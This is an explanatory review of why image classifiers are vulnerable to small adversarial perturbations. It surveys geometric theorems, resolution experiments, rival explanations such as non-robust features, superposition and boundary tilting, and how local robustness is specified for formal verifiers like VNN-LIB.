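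Robustly classified images must lie at least ε inside the region for their class, and shrinking a region by ε in many dimensions removes almost all of its volume. Reducing the radius of a 3,072-dimensional ball from 1 to 0.99 leaves 0.99³⁰⁷² of its volume, or about 4 parts in 10¹⁴. The Brunn–Minkowski theorem, a classical result about volumes, extends the argument to regions of other shapes.

Localization is necessary but not sufficient, because all the classes might occupy the same tiny set, in which case no classifier could be accurate. Pal and colleagues therefore add a separation condition: each class must have at least 1 − δ of its probability in its own set, and at most γ of its probability within 2ε of the other classes' sets. A classifier with a robust error of at most δ + γ then exists. It assigns a point to a class if the point lies within ε of that class's set and no other.

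They give an example on the same kind of sphere where Shafahi and colleagues proved adversarial inputs inevitable. One class lies within 0.1 of a pole, with a density that rises steeply towards it, and the other spreads evenly over the rest of the sphere. A flat boundary separates the two. Distance from the pole is uniformly distributed within the polar class, so a change of 0.01 can flip at most 10% of its members. Almost all of the other class lies near the equator, too far from the boundary for such a change to flip. The theorem still holds, but its bound guarantees nothing here because the polar class's density is unbounded at the pole, which makes U infinite.

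Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists, but their general theorem does not provide a way to train one. Training one might be computationally infeasible.

### The same pictures at several resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the premise and the predicted trend separately in June 2026. Earlier comparisons had mostly used datasets with different content or enlarged pictures artificially. They instead shrank large pictures from three collections:

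- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 pictures made by ten image generators, and the label is the generator.

To test localization, they enclosed each class in a box aligned with the directions in which its images vary. They computed λ, the negative logarithm of the box's volume, divided by n. A class spread over the whole cube would have λ near 0. If λ stays constant and positive as n grows, the volume shrinks exponentially with n.

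| λ, by image width | 32 | 48 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, average class | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| VegSeed, all images | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 2.31 |
| Food-30, average class | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| Food-30, all images | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB, average class | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |
| ResynthDB, all images | 1.17 | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.46 |

Because λ itself rises, the volumes shrink even faster than exponentially. At 96 by 96 pixels, an average VegSeed class fits in a box with about 10⁻³⁵⁰⁰⁰ of the cube's volume. The exact values are uncertain because fitting a box in 27,648 dimensions takes more than 27,648 images per class, and VegSeed has only 300. The researchers generated at least 30,000 by rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals, and the true classes are probably wider in directions that these alterations don't explore.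 Still, λ would have to be several orders of magnitude too high for the theorem to guarantee that small changes flip labels. Since U is at least one over the box's volume, the bound gives a guarantee only for mean squared changes above roughly λ/π. For λ = 0.80 this is 0.25, equivalent to changing every pixel by half the full brightness range.

The boxes give less information about separation. Most of the shrinkage also appears in the "all images" rows, presumably because neighbouring pixels in any photograph are similar. The class-specific shrinkage is much smaller. The researchers consider the stronger condition of Pal and colleagues generally intractable to check on real images.

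For the attacks, they trained 16 classifiers per collection at each of four resolutions, 192 networks in all. The 16 classifiers paired each of four network designs with ordinary training, adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input, or denoising. They recorded the mean squared change per pixel value at which the labels of 90% of the correctly labelled images had flipped. The table gives this figure, in millionths, for the most robust classifier at each resolution. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a chosen one.

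| Collection and attack | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, untargeted | 667 | 100 | 73.6 | 43.2 |
| VegSeed, targeted, average | 2,550 | 332 | 160 | 97.1 |
| VegSeed, targeted, hardest class | 4,170 | 450 | 219 | 136 |
| Food-30, untargeted | 315 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.6 |
| Food-30, targeted, average | 1,120 | 472 | 253 | 149 |
| Food-30, targeted, hardest class | 1,720 | 746 | 359 | 250 |
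| ResynthDB, untargeted | 71.1 | 37.5 | 6.48 | 3.28 |
| ResynthDB, targeted, average | 246 | 85.1 | 16.3 | 12.8 |
| ResynthDB, targeted, hardest class | 459 | 128 | 24.1 | 21.3 |

The values in every row fall as the resolution rises. For VegSeed, the root-mean-square untargeted change shrinks from about 6.6 grey levels per value to 1.7. This is the trend the theorems predict, even though the data are far from satisfying their premise. That doesn't contradict the theorems, because they give conditions under which adversarial inputs must exist, and such inputs can exist for other reasons when the conditions fail.

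The size of the fall in mean squared change also helps to distinguish between the explanations. With a fixed U, concentration on the cube would keep the Euclidean length of the change constant, so the mean squared change would fall 39-fold between 64 and 400 pixels, in proportion to the number of values. Copying pixels, as with the enlarged digits, would leave the mean squared change the same. For untargeted attacks, the measured falls were about 15-fold, 6-fold and 22-fold. Larger images therefore needed less change per pixel to flip, but the total Euclidean length of the change grew, from 2.9 to 4.6 on VegSeed and from 2.0 to 5.2 on Food-30.

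Training also greatly affects robustness at a fixed resolution. On Food-30 at 400 pixels, adversarial training raised the change needed to fool ResNet-50 from 1.72 to 56.8 millionths. Both versions had the same input space, so the normally trained network was far below any robustness limit set by geometry.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also extend the theorem to targeted attacks. If the target class's region fills at least a share V₀ of the cube, reaching it takes an extra Euclidean distance of about √(ln(1/V₀)/π), which does not grow with n. For a region that fills a thousandth of the cube, this is about 1.5. The proof relies on the same density ceiling, so the result is not guaranteed for these images either. In the measurements, the average targeted attack needed between 2.2 and 3.9 times the mean squared change of an untargeted one, or 1.5 to 2 times the Euclidean distance. The ratio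 fell steadily on Food-30 and mostly fell on VegSeed, but on ResynthDB it ended higher than it began. The researchers leave open whether the overall trend comes from geometry, the structure of real images, or the design of the networks.

### Why large random noise can miss a nearby boundary

The theorems concern the nearest adversarial input and do not explain why random noise so rarely produces one. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes a model in which adversarial inputs are close by but noise rarely produces them. Each of two classes fills a ball of radius 1, the centres are a small distance apart, say 0.1, and the classifier's boundary is the plane midway between them. In three dimensions, the balls would share more than nine-tenths of their volume. In many dimensions they share only a tiny fraction, because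 nearly every point of a ball lies close to the plane through its centre parallel to the boundary. Nearly every point is therefore about 0.05 from the boundary and on the correct side.

If the points are spread evenly and n = 10,000, the bounds in the paper give these figures:

- The classifier mislabels fewer than 2 points in a million.
- A change of length 0.1 straight towards the cut flips all but about 2 in a million.
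- A random change of length up to 0.5 flips fewer than 0.4%.

Random changes do so little because only about 1/√n of their length points towards the cut, the square-root ratio from the previous section.

Sutton and colleagues looked for the same combination in trained networks. They split CIFAR-10 into its 45 pairs of classes and trained a small convolutional network on each. For every image that a gradient attack could flip, they tried 2,000 random changes at each of four lengths, from 1 to 10 times the length of the successful attack. In the aeroplane-or-cat task, which they present as typical, even the longest random changes rarely flipped the label, although they made the aeroplane hard to recognise. Training on noisy images lowered accuracy and did little to prevent attacks from succeeding. A classifier can therefore pass a random-noise test even when nearly every image has an adversarial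 input close to it.

The model explains this gap better than it explains adversarial inputs themselves. Moving a point by 0.1 along the line between the centres turns a typical member of one class into an equally typical member of the other, so relabelling it is reasonable, whereas an altered panda photograph still shows a panda. The bounds also allow very little unevenness in the density. With these centres, they become useless in high dimensions if the density's peak is more than about 1.00125ⁿ times the uniform density. A more general version in the paper relaxes the assumptions and allows curved boundaries.

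### Human vision as a test case

The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues covers any assignment of labels to points in a high-dimensional space, including a person's naming of what is in a picture. If its premises held for photographs with a modest U, small ℓ2 changes would alter people's answers for most photographs too. Yet people generally give the same answer for an adversarial input as for the original. Pal and colleagues treat this as evidence that natural image classes must be localized, and later measurements fit that prediction. Human vision also poses a problem for the theorems that start from errors. People confuse a badly written 5 with a 6, but small changes to ordinary digits don't seem to cause such mistakes.

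This evidence is incomplete, because researchers find adversarial inputs for a network by following its gradient, and nobody can compute the gradient of a person's judgement. People withstand changes designed to fool networks, but some other small change might still fool them. Even so, their resistance makes it unlikely that the number of input dimensions alone causes networks' vulnerability.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look instead at the regions that networks assign to each class. They started from random noise, followed the gradient until a CIFAR-10 network was at least 90% confident in a class, and measured how many directions the resulting images varied in. For a standard network, they varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. A region that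 extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any image. Across 18 networks, higher robust accuracy went with lower-dimensional regions, down to about 250 dimensions for the most robust network. All these networks take inputs of the same size, so input dimension cannot explain the differences between them.

The correlation does not show that high-dimensional regions cause the vulnerability. If a network needs only a small change to become confident, the search stops close to its random starting points, so the images it collects keep the high dimension of the noise. The measured dimension may then partly reflect how small that change was. The comparison with people is also indirect, because Salvatore and colleagues measured collections of photographs rather than all the images people would accept as, say, a cat. Those images include drawings and heavily speckled photographs, so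 the dimension of the full set is probably higher than 10.

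## What trained networks learn that small changes can exploit

Because training affects robustness so strongly, researchers have also looked for causes in what a network learns. They have proposed faint patterns in the data, concepts packed too tightly inside the network, scores that reflect only a small part of the difference between classes, and decision boundaries that tilt towards the data. These explanations overlap, and none yet has decisive evidence from ordinary image classifiers.

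### Non-robust features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that adversarial changes work because they alter patterns that predict the label. They define a feature g(x) as any number computed from an image x. If the label y is either +1 or −1, a feature is useful when y·g(x) is positive on average, and robust when that average stays positive after an adversary changes every image, within ε, to make y·g(x) as small as possible. A *non-robust feature* is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use such features whether or not people can see them.

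In their main experiment, they trained a network on images that looked mislabelled. They took each training image, chose a target class, and made a small change that made an existing network return that class. For CIFAR-10, the change had an ℓ2 size of at most 0.5, or about two grey levels per value. They then relabelled the image with the target class, so a picture of a dog might carry the label "cat". They trained a new network only on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels. They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into nine broad groups.

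| Training images | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, target chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, target always the next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10%. The last row is the most informative because every dog there carried the same wrong label, so a network that learned what dogs look like would have mislabelled ordinary dogs. To reach 43.7%, the network had to rely on something in the small changes that also predicts the correct class in ordinary photographs.

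Preetum Nakkiran replied the same year in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He altered the attack so that its changes fooled one network but not others trained separately on the same data. When he relabelled these images and trained a new network on them, it learned nothing useful about ordinary photographs, so such changes can flip a label without carrying any feature that generalises. He also built a task in which every image was plain black or white with a little noise, and some training labels were wrong. Overall brightness solves this task robustly and there are no non-robust features to learn, yet the trained network still had adversarial inputs. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such attacks exist. They claimed that some adversarial changes are features, which their own relabelling experiment supports.

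The other half of the theory is that training on robust features alone should produce a robust network. The later paper *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li and colleagues, 2023), as cited in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024), found that networks trained on such features remain highly fragile under stronger attacks. If so, removing the faint patterns from the data does not remove the vulnerability.

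Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer another possible explanation for the relabelling result. They suggest that an adversarial change switches on a mixture of useful concepts inside the first network, and that the second network learns from this mixture. On their account, the weakness comes from how networks store concepts.

### Superposition

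A layer with 200 units holds 200 numbers, which define a point in a 200-dimensional space. Many researchers assume that a network represents a concept, such as fur or a wheel, as a direction in this space. Only 200 directions can be perpendicular to one another, but a network can store more concepts if their directions overlap slightly, which is called *superposition*. This works because few concepts are present in any one image, so the overlapping concepts rarely interfere with one another.

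An attacker can exploit many overlaps between concept directions at once. Suppose the direction for one concept overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others. Raising all 50 by 0.05 raises the network's measure of the first concept by 0.1 × 0.05 × 50 = 0.25, even though that concept is absent. The small changes add up across concepts as they do across pixels. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that such interference might explain adversarial inputs.

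Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on toy networks that compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Because these networks don't assign labels, the researchers measured vulnerability by how much a change of 10% of the average input's length worsened the reconstruction. They controlled superposition indirectly by varying how often each feature appeared, since networks store more features when each one is rare. Across 30 networks, with features present between 100% and 10% of the time, vulnerability rose with the number of features stored per hidden unit, but dipped where networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

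Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse effect and found that adversarial training made the toy networks store fewer features per unit. However, the networks were often more robust than that reduction would predict. The researchers conjecture that robustness depends on how the overlaps between features are arranged as well as how many there are.

For real images they used ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, in four versions trained against changes of ℓ2 size 0, 1, 3 and 5. Because the concepts in such a network can't be counted directly, they trained sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rebuild a layer's values from a few active features at a time, and took poor reconstruction as a sign of superposition. The more robust versions gave better reconstructions. Attacks also activated more features. In the last stage of the network, ordinary images activated 126 features on average,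 while images altered by projected gradient descent (many small gradient steps, each clipped back to within the limit) activated 351. Images altered by the fast gradient sign method activated only 128.

In ResNet-18, the researchers used adversarial training to manipulate robustness. They acknowledge that they had no way to manipulate superposition in that network, so the experiment cannot show that superposition makes a real classifier vulnerable. Adversarial training also changes many other things about a network, and some of those changes might make its layers easier to reconstruct.

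Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) come closer to a direct test in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (earlier titled *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*). In their artificial task, each class has its own group of inputs, and the true label is the class whose inputs have the largest sum. A linear network must find this label after compressing k classes into m hidden units. Because the rule is explicit, they could recompute the true label after every attack and count only input changes that did not alter it.

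With as many hidden units as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial inputs. With m fixed, robust accuracy fell steadily as k grew. In this setting, then, crowding causes vulnerability. However, a network with too few units cannot compute the true rule exactly, so it must be wrong on some inputs, which an attacker can look for. The changes found by projected gradient descent were also reported to have a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the theoretically best change. This result is less informative, because in a linear network the best change is the gradient of the margin, which the attack follows anyway, so the two should agree with or without superposition.

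Results from the artificial task also suggest why attacks transfer between networks. When the classes' inputs were independent, networks trained from different random starts arranged their directions differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. Pairing the inputs of some classes raised the transfer rate to 33%. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements, and 98% of attacks transferred.

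For photographs, Stevinson and colleagues used vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and combine information across them. They placed a narrow layer before the final scores and measured how an attack from "truck" to "car" changed the scores of other classes, such as "horse" and "ship". They then compared these changes with those predicted from the overlaps between class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two units in the narrow layer and 0.16 with ten. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it was 0.61 with 20 units and 0.34 with 100. Some of the agreement in the narrowest layers is unavoidable, because ten scores computed from two numbers cannot vary independently. The correlation also describes only which scores an attack disturbs, and does not measure how small a change can flip the label.

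The causal evidence that superposition helps small changes succeed therefore comes from toy networks, and the evidence for image classifiers is indirect. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey et al., 2026) reports the related finding that networks whose structure makes them easy to compress are more vulnerable, even under adversarial training.

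### Feature compression

An older explanation for adversarial fragility is that classifiers discard most of their input. Xie, Yi and colleagues (2019) make this argument in *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers*, using the example of an MNIST network that reduces 784 pixel values to ten scores. But compression alone doesn't make a classifier fragile. Even a classifier that computes a single number from an image can be robust if small pixel changes have little effect on that number.

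In the two-page AAAI conference abstract *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2026) make the idea precise by comparing a network with the best possible classifier for the same data. As a two-pixel example, let each image be z₁ × (5, 0) + z₂ × (1, 0.2), where z₁ and z₂ are +1 or −1 and the label is z₂. The four images are (6, 0.2) and (−4, 0.2) in one class, and (4, −0.2) and (−6, −0.2) in the other. A linear classifier can get all four right using only the second pixel, but then a change of 0.2 moves any image to the boundary. The nearest images of opposite classes are 2.04 apart, so a classifier that picks the label of the nearest known image withstands any change shorter than 1.02. The linear classifier has 0.2 / 1.02, or about 20%, of the achievable robustness, because it uses only that share of the difference between the classes.

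In the general version, an image has d values and d hidden signs. Each sign multiplies its own random list of d numbers, and the last sign is the label. A linear network that outputs exactly +1 or −1 for every image can use only the part of the last list not shared with the others. That part typically has a length of about 1, however large d is, while the whole list has a length of about √d, so the network's robustness is about 1/√d of the best possible.

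This √d differs from the one in the earlier comparison of chosen and random changes. In the longer version of their work, Gao and colleagues note that the best classifier also withstands random changes about √d times as large as the chosen changes it withstands. Even an excellent classifier therefore has a gap between random and worst-case changes, so the gap alone cannot explain why networks are so fragile.

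The theory was tested on linear networks trained on data with d = 12. The predicted ratio is the length of the usable remainder divided by the length of the whole list. The measured ratio is the cosine of the angle between the network's learned weights and that list. This cosine gives the average distance to the boundary on the same scale as the predicted ratio.

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
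|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Measured | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

Nine of the ten runs match the prediction closely. The two ratios are equal by geometry once the weights point in the predicted direction, so the experiment tests whether training finds that direction. In run 7 it did not, and the network was about ten times as robust as predicted while still labelling every training image correctly. This is possible because training only requires the correct class to have the larger score, whereas the theorem assumes exact outputs.

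The ten runs were also selected. In a larger batch of 50, Gao and colleagues kept the 20 networks that reached perfect training accuracy. Among the 18 of these whose weights pointed close to the predicted direction, the predicted ratio averaged 0.33 and the measured ratio averaged 0.36. Random lists of this length would give an average prediction of about 0.24, so the discarded runs probably included many of the most fragile cases.

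The predictions fit less well on real images. For MNIST, the researchers took five 7s and blacked out part of each one's top stroke until a convolutional network read it as a 1. They treated half the distance between the two versions as the change that a good classifier should withstand. The attacks needed 25%, 69%, 57%, 82% and 81% of that distance. The cosine at the original image predicts 22%, 32%, 28%, 27% and 33%, which is far too low in four cases. A second prediction, which follows the gradient along the whole path between the two versions, gives 28%, 61%, 56%, 35% and 80%, which is far off only for the fourth digit.

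For ImageNet, Gao and colleagues compared four photographs of English springers with photographs of Afghan hounds. The path-based predictions were 3% to 8% of half the distance between the photographs, and the published attack lengths work out to 6% to 7%. The four attack lengths were almost identical, between 5.80 and 5.87, which suggests that they reflect the attack's step size more than each photograph's distance from the boundary. Two photographs of dogs differ in pose and background as well as breed, a problem the researchers avoided with the digits by editing a single image.

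In February 2026, the University of Iowa (2026) announced this work as mathematical evidence of why even the most advanced AI systems are easy to trick. The announcement refers to a different paper on the same theory by the same nine authors, *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural networks* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which the ICLR conference had accepted. The theory closely matches numerical results only for small linear networks, so the announcement's wording goes well beyond the tests.

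### Boundary tilting

Real images occupy a thin region of the space of possible images, and classifiers are trained only on images from that region. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argue that a boundary can separate two classes perfectly within this region and still pass very close to all the images if, outside the region, the boundary tilts toward it.

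Suppose the first pixel, x₁, is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the second pixel, x₂, is always within 0.01 of zero. The sign of x₁ labels every image correctly, and the boundary where x₁ = 0 is a distance of 1 from a typical image. The sign of x₁ + 10x₂ also labels every image correctly, because the second term never exceeds 0.1 in size. But its boundary is only 1/√101, or about 0.1, from a typical image, because an attacker can move the second pixel further than it ever varies in the data. Increasing the weight on x₂ brings the boundary arbitrarily close to typical images, and the labels stay correct as long as the second pixel varies little enough.

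Tanay and Griffin measure how far a classifier's boundary leans by the angle between the classifier's weights and the line joining the average images of the two classes. The *nearest-centroid classifier*, whose weights follow that line, assigns each image to the class with the closer average. They found that regularisation, a penalty on large weights during training, controls the lean in linear support vector machines. A heavy penalty brought the classifier close to the nearest-centroid one, and adversarial inputs were then at their weakest. When the penalty was very light, the classifier fitted chance patterns in the training data and its boundary leaned further.

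They also describe a linear classifier with no adversarial inputs. In images of 100 by 100 pixels, the left half is random noise and the right half is entirely black for one class and white for the other. A support vector machine learns to ignore the noise and weigh the whole right half, so changing its label requires visibly turning black into white. Linearity alone therefore doesn't make a classifier vulnerable to invisible changes.

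The mathematics covers flat boundaries, but for deep networks the theory is mainly an informal picture. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took relevant measurements in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, though they did not set out to test the theory. For 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they found the shortest change that flipped the label, then the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly, and for normally trained networks the changes became noticeable only beyond the fiftieth direction. This counts against Szegedy and colleagues' early suggestion that adversarial inputs sit in scattered pockets, and it fits Tanay and Griffin's picture of a boundary that runs close to the data over a wide area.

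The boundaries near photographs must curve, because flat ones could not produce this result. A direction at right angles to the shortest route runs parallel to a flat boundary and never meets it. With ten classes, nine boundaries separate an image's class from the others, so flat boundaries could account for at most nine such directions. Paiton and colleagues measured the boundaries directly and confirmed that they curve. They also found that training method affected the distance and curvature of the boundary much more than architecture or test accuracy did.

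### Where the explanations agree and disagree

Feature compression and boundary tilting measure the same thing in the linear case. In Gao and colleagues' artificial data, the other signs cancel out of each class's average image, so the list of numbers attached to the last sign gives the direction of the line between the two averages. The ratio they measured is therefore the cosine of Tanay and Griffin's angle. The second pixel in the four-image example is also a non-robust feature, because it predicts the label perfectly but a tiny change to it reverses the prediction.

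The theories imply different remedies. If non-robust features are the cause, removing them from the training data should help. Gao and colleagues argue against this because such a feature may be one component of a larger robust feature, and a robust classifier needs the missing components added back. If boundaries tilt because of overfitting, heavier regularisation should help. It would not help the linear classifier in the four-image example, which was trained on every possible image and so cannot overfit. In that example, the nearest-centroid classifier misclassifies two of the four images, so robustness without loss of accuracy requires a more flexible classifier.

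Tanay and Griffin found that regularisation made linear classifiers less vulnerable, but the superposition explanation predicts the opposite effect. Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a common form of regularisation, in vision transformers without a narrow layer. The number of dimensions that held 95% of the variation in the last layer fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between predicted and actual side effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They conclude that regularisation may make networks more vulnerable. Measuring the smallest successful change at each level of weight decay in the same networks would test the two predictions.

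Widening a network while keeping its training data fixed would test whether its vulnerability comes from superposition or from non-robust features. The extra width should reduce interference, but the faint patterns in the data would remain as useful as before. The lightly regularised transformer already had 29 effective dimensions for ten classes, so crowding among the class directions is unlikely to explain why ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are easy to fool. Crowding in earlier layers remains a possible cause. Those layers represent far more concepts, and nobody has a full list of them.

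Transfer between networks is less useful for telling the theories apart, because both shared patterns in the data and similar arrangements of concepts would explain it. Attacks that fool only one network, like Nakkiran's, count only against the claim that every adversarial change is a feature. They are compatible with superposition when networks arrange their concepts differently, and with tilting when each network overfits in its own way.

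## Writing the requirement as a range for every pixel

A developer can require that small changes to an image not change its label, even without knowing which explanation of adversarial inputs is right. The requirement needs only a starting image and an exact description of the changes that must not affect the label. The most common description gives each pixel its own range of values.

### The property and the box

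Let f(x) again be the label of an image x with pixel values between 0 and 1. *Decision consistency* at x, which most papers call local robustness, means that f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ in a chosen neighbourhood of x. If no pixel may move by more than ε, the neighbourhood contains every image whose values all satisfy

max(0, xᵢ − ε) ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ min(1, xᵢ + ε).

These images form the *pixel-range box*. The label holds throughout the box exactly when the margin of the original class is above zero for every image in it. The same form works for other kinds of data. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) use a lower and an upper bound for each input of a network that detects faults in satellites. They note that a draft aerospace standard, ED-324/ARP6983, calls this property "stability", which is different from the numerical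 stability of an algorithm.

For ε = 8/255, or eight grey levels, the ranges look like this:

| Original value | Lowest | Highest | Values allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 11 | 12 |
| 100 | 92 | 108 | 17 |
| 250 | 242 | 255 | 14 |

If all 784 pixels of an MNIST-sized image lie between 8 and 247, each has 17 allowed values, and the box holds 17⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁹⁶⁵, distinct 8-bit images. Pure black or white pixels have only nine allowed values each, but even the box around an image made entirely of them holds about 10⁷⁴⁸ images, too many for any computer to test.

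Verifiers, the programs that prove or refute the property, usually let each pixel take any real value in its range. A proof then covers every 8-bit image in the box, as well as images with pixel values between the grey levels. A counterexample may have such in-between values, so rounding it to 8 bits may restore the original label, as it might for the panda.

Many networks also expect normalized inputs, so a program first subtracts the average pixel value of the training images and divides by the standard deviation. The subtraction moves the box without changing its width, but the division rescales ε. With a standard deviation of 0.25, an ε of 0.031 becomes about 0.125. Anyone who applies 0.031 to the normalized values by mistake will check a box of only two grey levels. Colour channels often have different standard deviations, so the rescaled ε can differ between the three channels.

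A small ε still allows a large total change. Changing all 3,072 values of a 32 by 32 colour image by 8/255 reaches a corner of the box, at an ℓ2 distance of 0.0314 × √3072 = 1.74. That is more than three times the ℓ2 limit of 0.5 in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment. However, their limit allows a single pixel value to change by half the brightness range, while the box allows a change of only 8/255. Neither neighbourhood contains the other, so a proof for one does not cover the other.

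### Specification files

A verifier reads the network from one file, usually in a format called ONNX, and the property from another. The standard format for the property is VNN-LIB, which the field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, also uses. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, in *Standardization of Neural Networks Verification*, describe a property as a precondition that bounds the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. For a handwritten 7 whose first pixel has the value 100, the file would contain lines like these:

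```
(declare-const X_0 Real)       ; one line per pixel
(declare-const Y_0 Real)       ; one line per class
(assert (>= X_0 0.360784))     ; 92/255, rounded down
(assert (<= X_0 0.423530))     ; 108/255, rounded up
...
(assert (or (>= Y_0 Y_7) (>= Y_1 Y_7) ... (>= Y_9 Y_7)))
```

The last line states the opposite of what the developer wants, that some other digit scores at least as high as 7. The verifier searches for pixel values that satisfy every line. If it finds some, they form an adversarial input, and the verifier reports "satisfiable". If it proves that none exist, it reports "unsatisfiable", and the label stays 7 for every image in the box.

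*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that VNN-LIB can only express a search for an input that satisfies the constraints, so the developer has to negate the property by hand. This is easy to get wrong. If the last line said "and" instead of "or", the verifier would search for an image on which all nine other classes outscore class 7 at once. It might correctly report that there is none, even though the pixel ranges still contained ordinary adversarial inputs.

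The files are also long. With 784 pixels and ten classes, the example needs 794 declarations and 1,568 bounds. Cordeiro and colleagues complain that a similar file takes a couple of thousand lines to express one line of mathematics. A 224 by 224 colour image needs 301,056 bounds.

*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced a revised format in December 2025. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), written by the format's developers, lists the faults of the first version. That version had no official grammar, so verifiers read incompatible dialects. Users also could not specify whether a verifier should treat numbers as exact reals or as the 32-bit approximations that a deployed network computes with. The new version has a grammar and declared number types, but its assertions still refer to individual pixels, so the files remain long.

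Higher-level languages make the requirement shorter to write. Vehicle is one such language. Its tutorial, *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, defines robustness around an image in four lines, and the compiler writes the detailed queries. The tutorial checks MNIST digits at ε = 0.005, a little over one grey level. The program runs nine queries for each image, presumably one for each rival digit.

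### Consistency without correctness

Decision consistency, like the prediction-change definition of an adversarial input, does not depend on the true label. A classifier that labels every image "7" would pass on every image at any ε, but it would be right only 10% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of each digit.

Vehicle's version tests both consistency and correctness by comparing the new label with the one in the dataset. Most studies instead check only images that the network labels correctly, so their percentages apply only to those images. Robust accuracy over the whole test set is lower.

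The property also concerns one image at a time. Vehicle's specification can return a verdict for each image or one for the whole dataset, but the tutorial warns that the dataset verdict is unlikely to be "true", because one failing image makes it false. Published results therefore give the share of images for which the property holds.

That share, like test accuracy, is an estimate for future images. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that developers would like to cover every input the network will meet in use, but nobody can define that set mathematically, so they settle for small regions around known images. A new photograph will almost certainly differ from each of those images by more than eight grey levels at some pixel, so someone has to run the verifier on the new photograph to guarantee its label.

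### Why the label cannot hold around every image

The simplest form of *global robustness* requires the label to stay the same within ε of every possible image. This is too strong, because only a classifier that gives all images the same label can meet it. An image labelled "cat" can be turned into an image labelled "dog" in steps that change no pixel by more than ε. If no step could change the label, the dog image would also be labelled "cat". The argument applies whenever such steps connect any two inputs, which for 8-bit images means whenever ε is at least one grey level.

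Leino and colleagues avoid this by adding an abstain region along the decision boundary, where the classifier may decline to answer. The requirement becomes that no two images within ε of each other receive different labels, not counting abstentions. A single permitted change can then turn "cat" into an abstention but not into "dog".

It is enough to abstain on every image that has a differently labelled image within ε/2. If two images within ε of each other were labelled "cat" and "dog" without abstention, the image halfway between them would need both labels. But a normally trained network would have to abstain on nearly every photograph, because nearly every photograph is close to a boundary. The approach is useful only if training also moves the boundary away from the images. In practice, Leino and colleagues use a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the scores can change, to decide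 when to abstain.

Cordeiro and colleagues mention a related compromise, confidence-based robustness, which allows label changes only for inputs close to the boundary. Any such property compares the network's outputs on two unknown images, but the first version of VNN-LIB could describe only one run of one network. According to Roy and colleagues, users worked around this by merging two copies into a single network file, so the file they verified was not the one they deployed. The new version lets a query declare two copies of the same network, so a verifier can reuse results from one for the other.

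### Choosing ε

*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) lets the user choose the size of the neighbourhood and assumes that a person would give every image in it the same class. If the neighbourhood contains images of another class, a proof that the classifier gives every image the same label also shows that it mislabels those images.

The property can hold for two images with different labels only if ε is less than half their ℓ∞ distance. Otherwise their boxes overlap, and any image in both would need two labels. At ε = 0.5, for example, every box contains the plain mid-grey image. This limit rarely matters for digits, because two different digits usually differ by almost the full brightness range at some pixel, and the values of ε in use are much smaller, such as the 0.03 and 0.05 that VNN-COMP has used for MNIST.

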